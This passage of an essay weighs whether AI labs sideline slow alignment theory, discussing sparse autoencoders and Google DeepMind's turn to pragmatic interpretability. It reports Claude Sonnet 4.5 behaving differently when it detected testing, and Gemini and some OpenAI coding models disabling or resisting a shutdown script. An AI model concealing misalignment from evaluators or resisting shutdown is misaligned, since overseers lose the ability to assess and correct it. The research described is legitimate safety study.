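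Aaronson and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, have worked out when Christiano's question makes sense. In some random networks, the output hardly depends on the input, so there is nothing interesting to explain. For networks that are exponentially wider than they are deep, they proved that different inputs give nearly independent outputs exactly when the function inside each artificial neuron averages zero on normally distributed inputs. A function that is never negative, such as the popular ReLU, must be shifted downwards to meet this condition. Aaronson says the result lets people ask Christiano's question properly but doesn't answer it.

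A university with a three-year grant is a good place to produce such a result. A lab manager might have found it hard to defend a paper that made a question precise without answering it. This somewhat supports the mildest workflow claim, that theory is better done outside labs. But Aaronson had always planned to return to his university, so his departure isn't evidence that OpenAI pushed him out.

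### Interpretability as a slow bet

Mechanistic interpretability is the best example of slow alignment research that labs funded on a large scale. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that for decades people assumed nobody could understand what happens inside a neural network. Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers in the 2024 count. Delaney and colleagues found only indirect commercial benefits from interpretability and thought Anthropic's history and values might explain its enthusiasm.

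The work was ambitious, but it regularly produced results that could be shown. In 2024, for example, Anthropic's researchers found patterns inside a medium-sized language model that corresponded to ideas such as deception and unsafe code, and changed the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening them. A manager could see a demonstration like this long before anyone understood the whole network. The funding for this work therefore fits either explanation, as does the funding for the reasoning programme.

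Many of these results came from sparse autoencoders. At a given point in its calculations, a network's state is a long list of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite it as a sum of a few meaningful parts,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant, each d is a direction that the autoencoder has learned and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. Training makes the approximation accurate while keeping most of the f's at zero. Researchers hope that each d will correspond to one idea, such as a city or a lie.

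Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on this technique and then changed course. At the start of December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team would now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on "proxy tasks", tests on current models that stand in for the real goal. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already stopped hoping for full reverse-engineering by July 2025, when the podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed him.

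Several of the team's reasons concern how well sparse autoencoders worked. The approximation above always left an error, which showed no sign of going away. The team had predicted that detectors built from sparse autoencoders would work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false. The technique was good at finding things researchers hadn't thought to look for, but simpler methods worked better when researchers knew what they wanted to find.

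A case from Anthropic impressed the team. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misalignment on the company's existing tests, apparently because it could detect that it was being tested. Researchers recorded the model's internal state on two prompts, one about a test and one about a real user, and subtracted one state from the other. When they removed the difference from the model's calculations, it showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. Years of work on sparse autoencoders had not produced a better method than this subtraction.

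In the first half of 2024, the team measured its progress by the accuracy of the approximation at a given level of sparsity, and that accuracy improved. Yet Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, said he didn't think he had learned much in that time. Visible progress had kept the team on work whose value it couldn't judge. A legibility filter can therefore do harm by keeping weak projects as well as by removing good ones. The team responded by choosing a better measure, which gives some support to Shai's view that concrete tests protect researchers from fooling themselves.

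Other reasons for the turn would count against any slow theory, however good. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and especially values work that would pay off in two to five, in case advanced AI arrives soon. It is sceptical of long-term bets with no way to check progress. It tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is promising, and recommends that researchers who still have no proxy task extend the time only once. Nanda says the team also filters for problems it can study "on today's models". Altair spent three years thinking, long enough for about 78 two-week checks, and by Altair's own account had nothing in that time that could have passed one.

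The rules are somewhat flexible. The team accepts that work on new network architectures needs more time, and says it would be delighted if someone showed that a complicated mathematical method works on an important task. But where today's models offer only very poor proxy tasks, it usually advises waiting for more capable models. Under that advice, a corrigibility theorist who believes that no current model shows the relevant behaviour would also have to wait.

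In the appendix to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team denies that it changed course to prove its usefulness to Google. It says that it has a lot of autonomy and believes its new approach is the best one. People who depend on an employer would probably say this in any case, but the team also cites experimental results that anyone can examine and points out that researchers outside the large AI companies had argued for something similar. The filter in this case seems to come from the team's own beliefs about how science makes progress.

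Richard Ngo disputed those beliefs, replying that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that looking for a practical payoff within ten years steers people away from important discoveries. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller improvements. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the greatest breakthroughs and that its members disagree about how much of it to do. But it thinks the field already has too much undirected research because researchers enjoy it.

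*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical essay, adds that the comparison is unfair to research aimed at understanding. Methods that look inside a network take more effort, but people compare them with easier methods that don't, so the research that survives is whatever did well on the test. This selection is a legibility filter in the strict sense. The objection is strong when the test is only whether a method changes a model's behaviour, but weaker when the test is about understanding, as it was when the team investigated why Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down.

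The team began by reading the model's written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused about whether to finish its mathematics problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers said clearly that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Reading the reasoning took little effort and gave the team both an explanation and a way to check it. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still resisted occasionally after the same clarification, so the explanation may not cover every model.

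Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which worked on the Sonnet tests, prefers to explore freely and uses objective tasks mainly to check its findings at the end. Google DeepMind's team considers this group unusually successful and thinks its skill justifies the freedom, but doesn't expect the same to hold for most researchers. A newcomer with an unproven theory is unlikely to receive the same trust.

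### Scoring the cases

| Case | Workflow explanation | Quality explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few mathematical papers in the counts | Fits | Fits | Either |
| Model organisms grew and safety by design didn't | Fits well | Fits | Either, leaning towards workflow |
| Debate theory at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Fits | Fits | Either |
| Causal models at Google DeepMind | Fits poorly | Fits | Quality |
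| OpenAI's unused watermark | Fits, through commercial rewards | Fits poorly | Workflow |
| Aaronson's wider search for useful theory | Fits poorly | Fits well | Quality |
| Labs' funding of interpretability | Fits | Fits | Either |
| Google DeepMind's turn in interpretability | Fits partly, through the researchers' own rules | Fits well | Quality, with a legibility filter |

Adding up the results would be a mistake. The cases overlap, since Christiano and Irving helped to shape several of them, and the watermark's score reflects commercial caution more than slow mathematics. Nearly all the cases also concern work that a lab had already accepted. The table omits theorists whom no lab would hire and definitions that researchers abandoned before showing them to anyone. If the workflow explanation is right, most of the losses would be in this missing work. The outside reviews of MIRI's papers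 cover some of the work that labs never took on, but they cover only one organisation and are a decade old.
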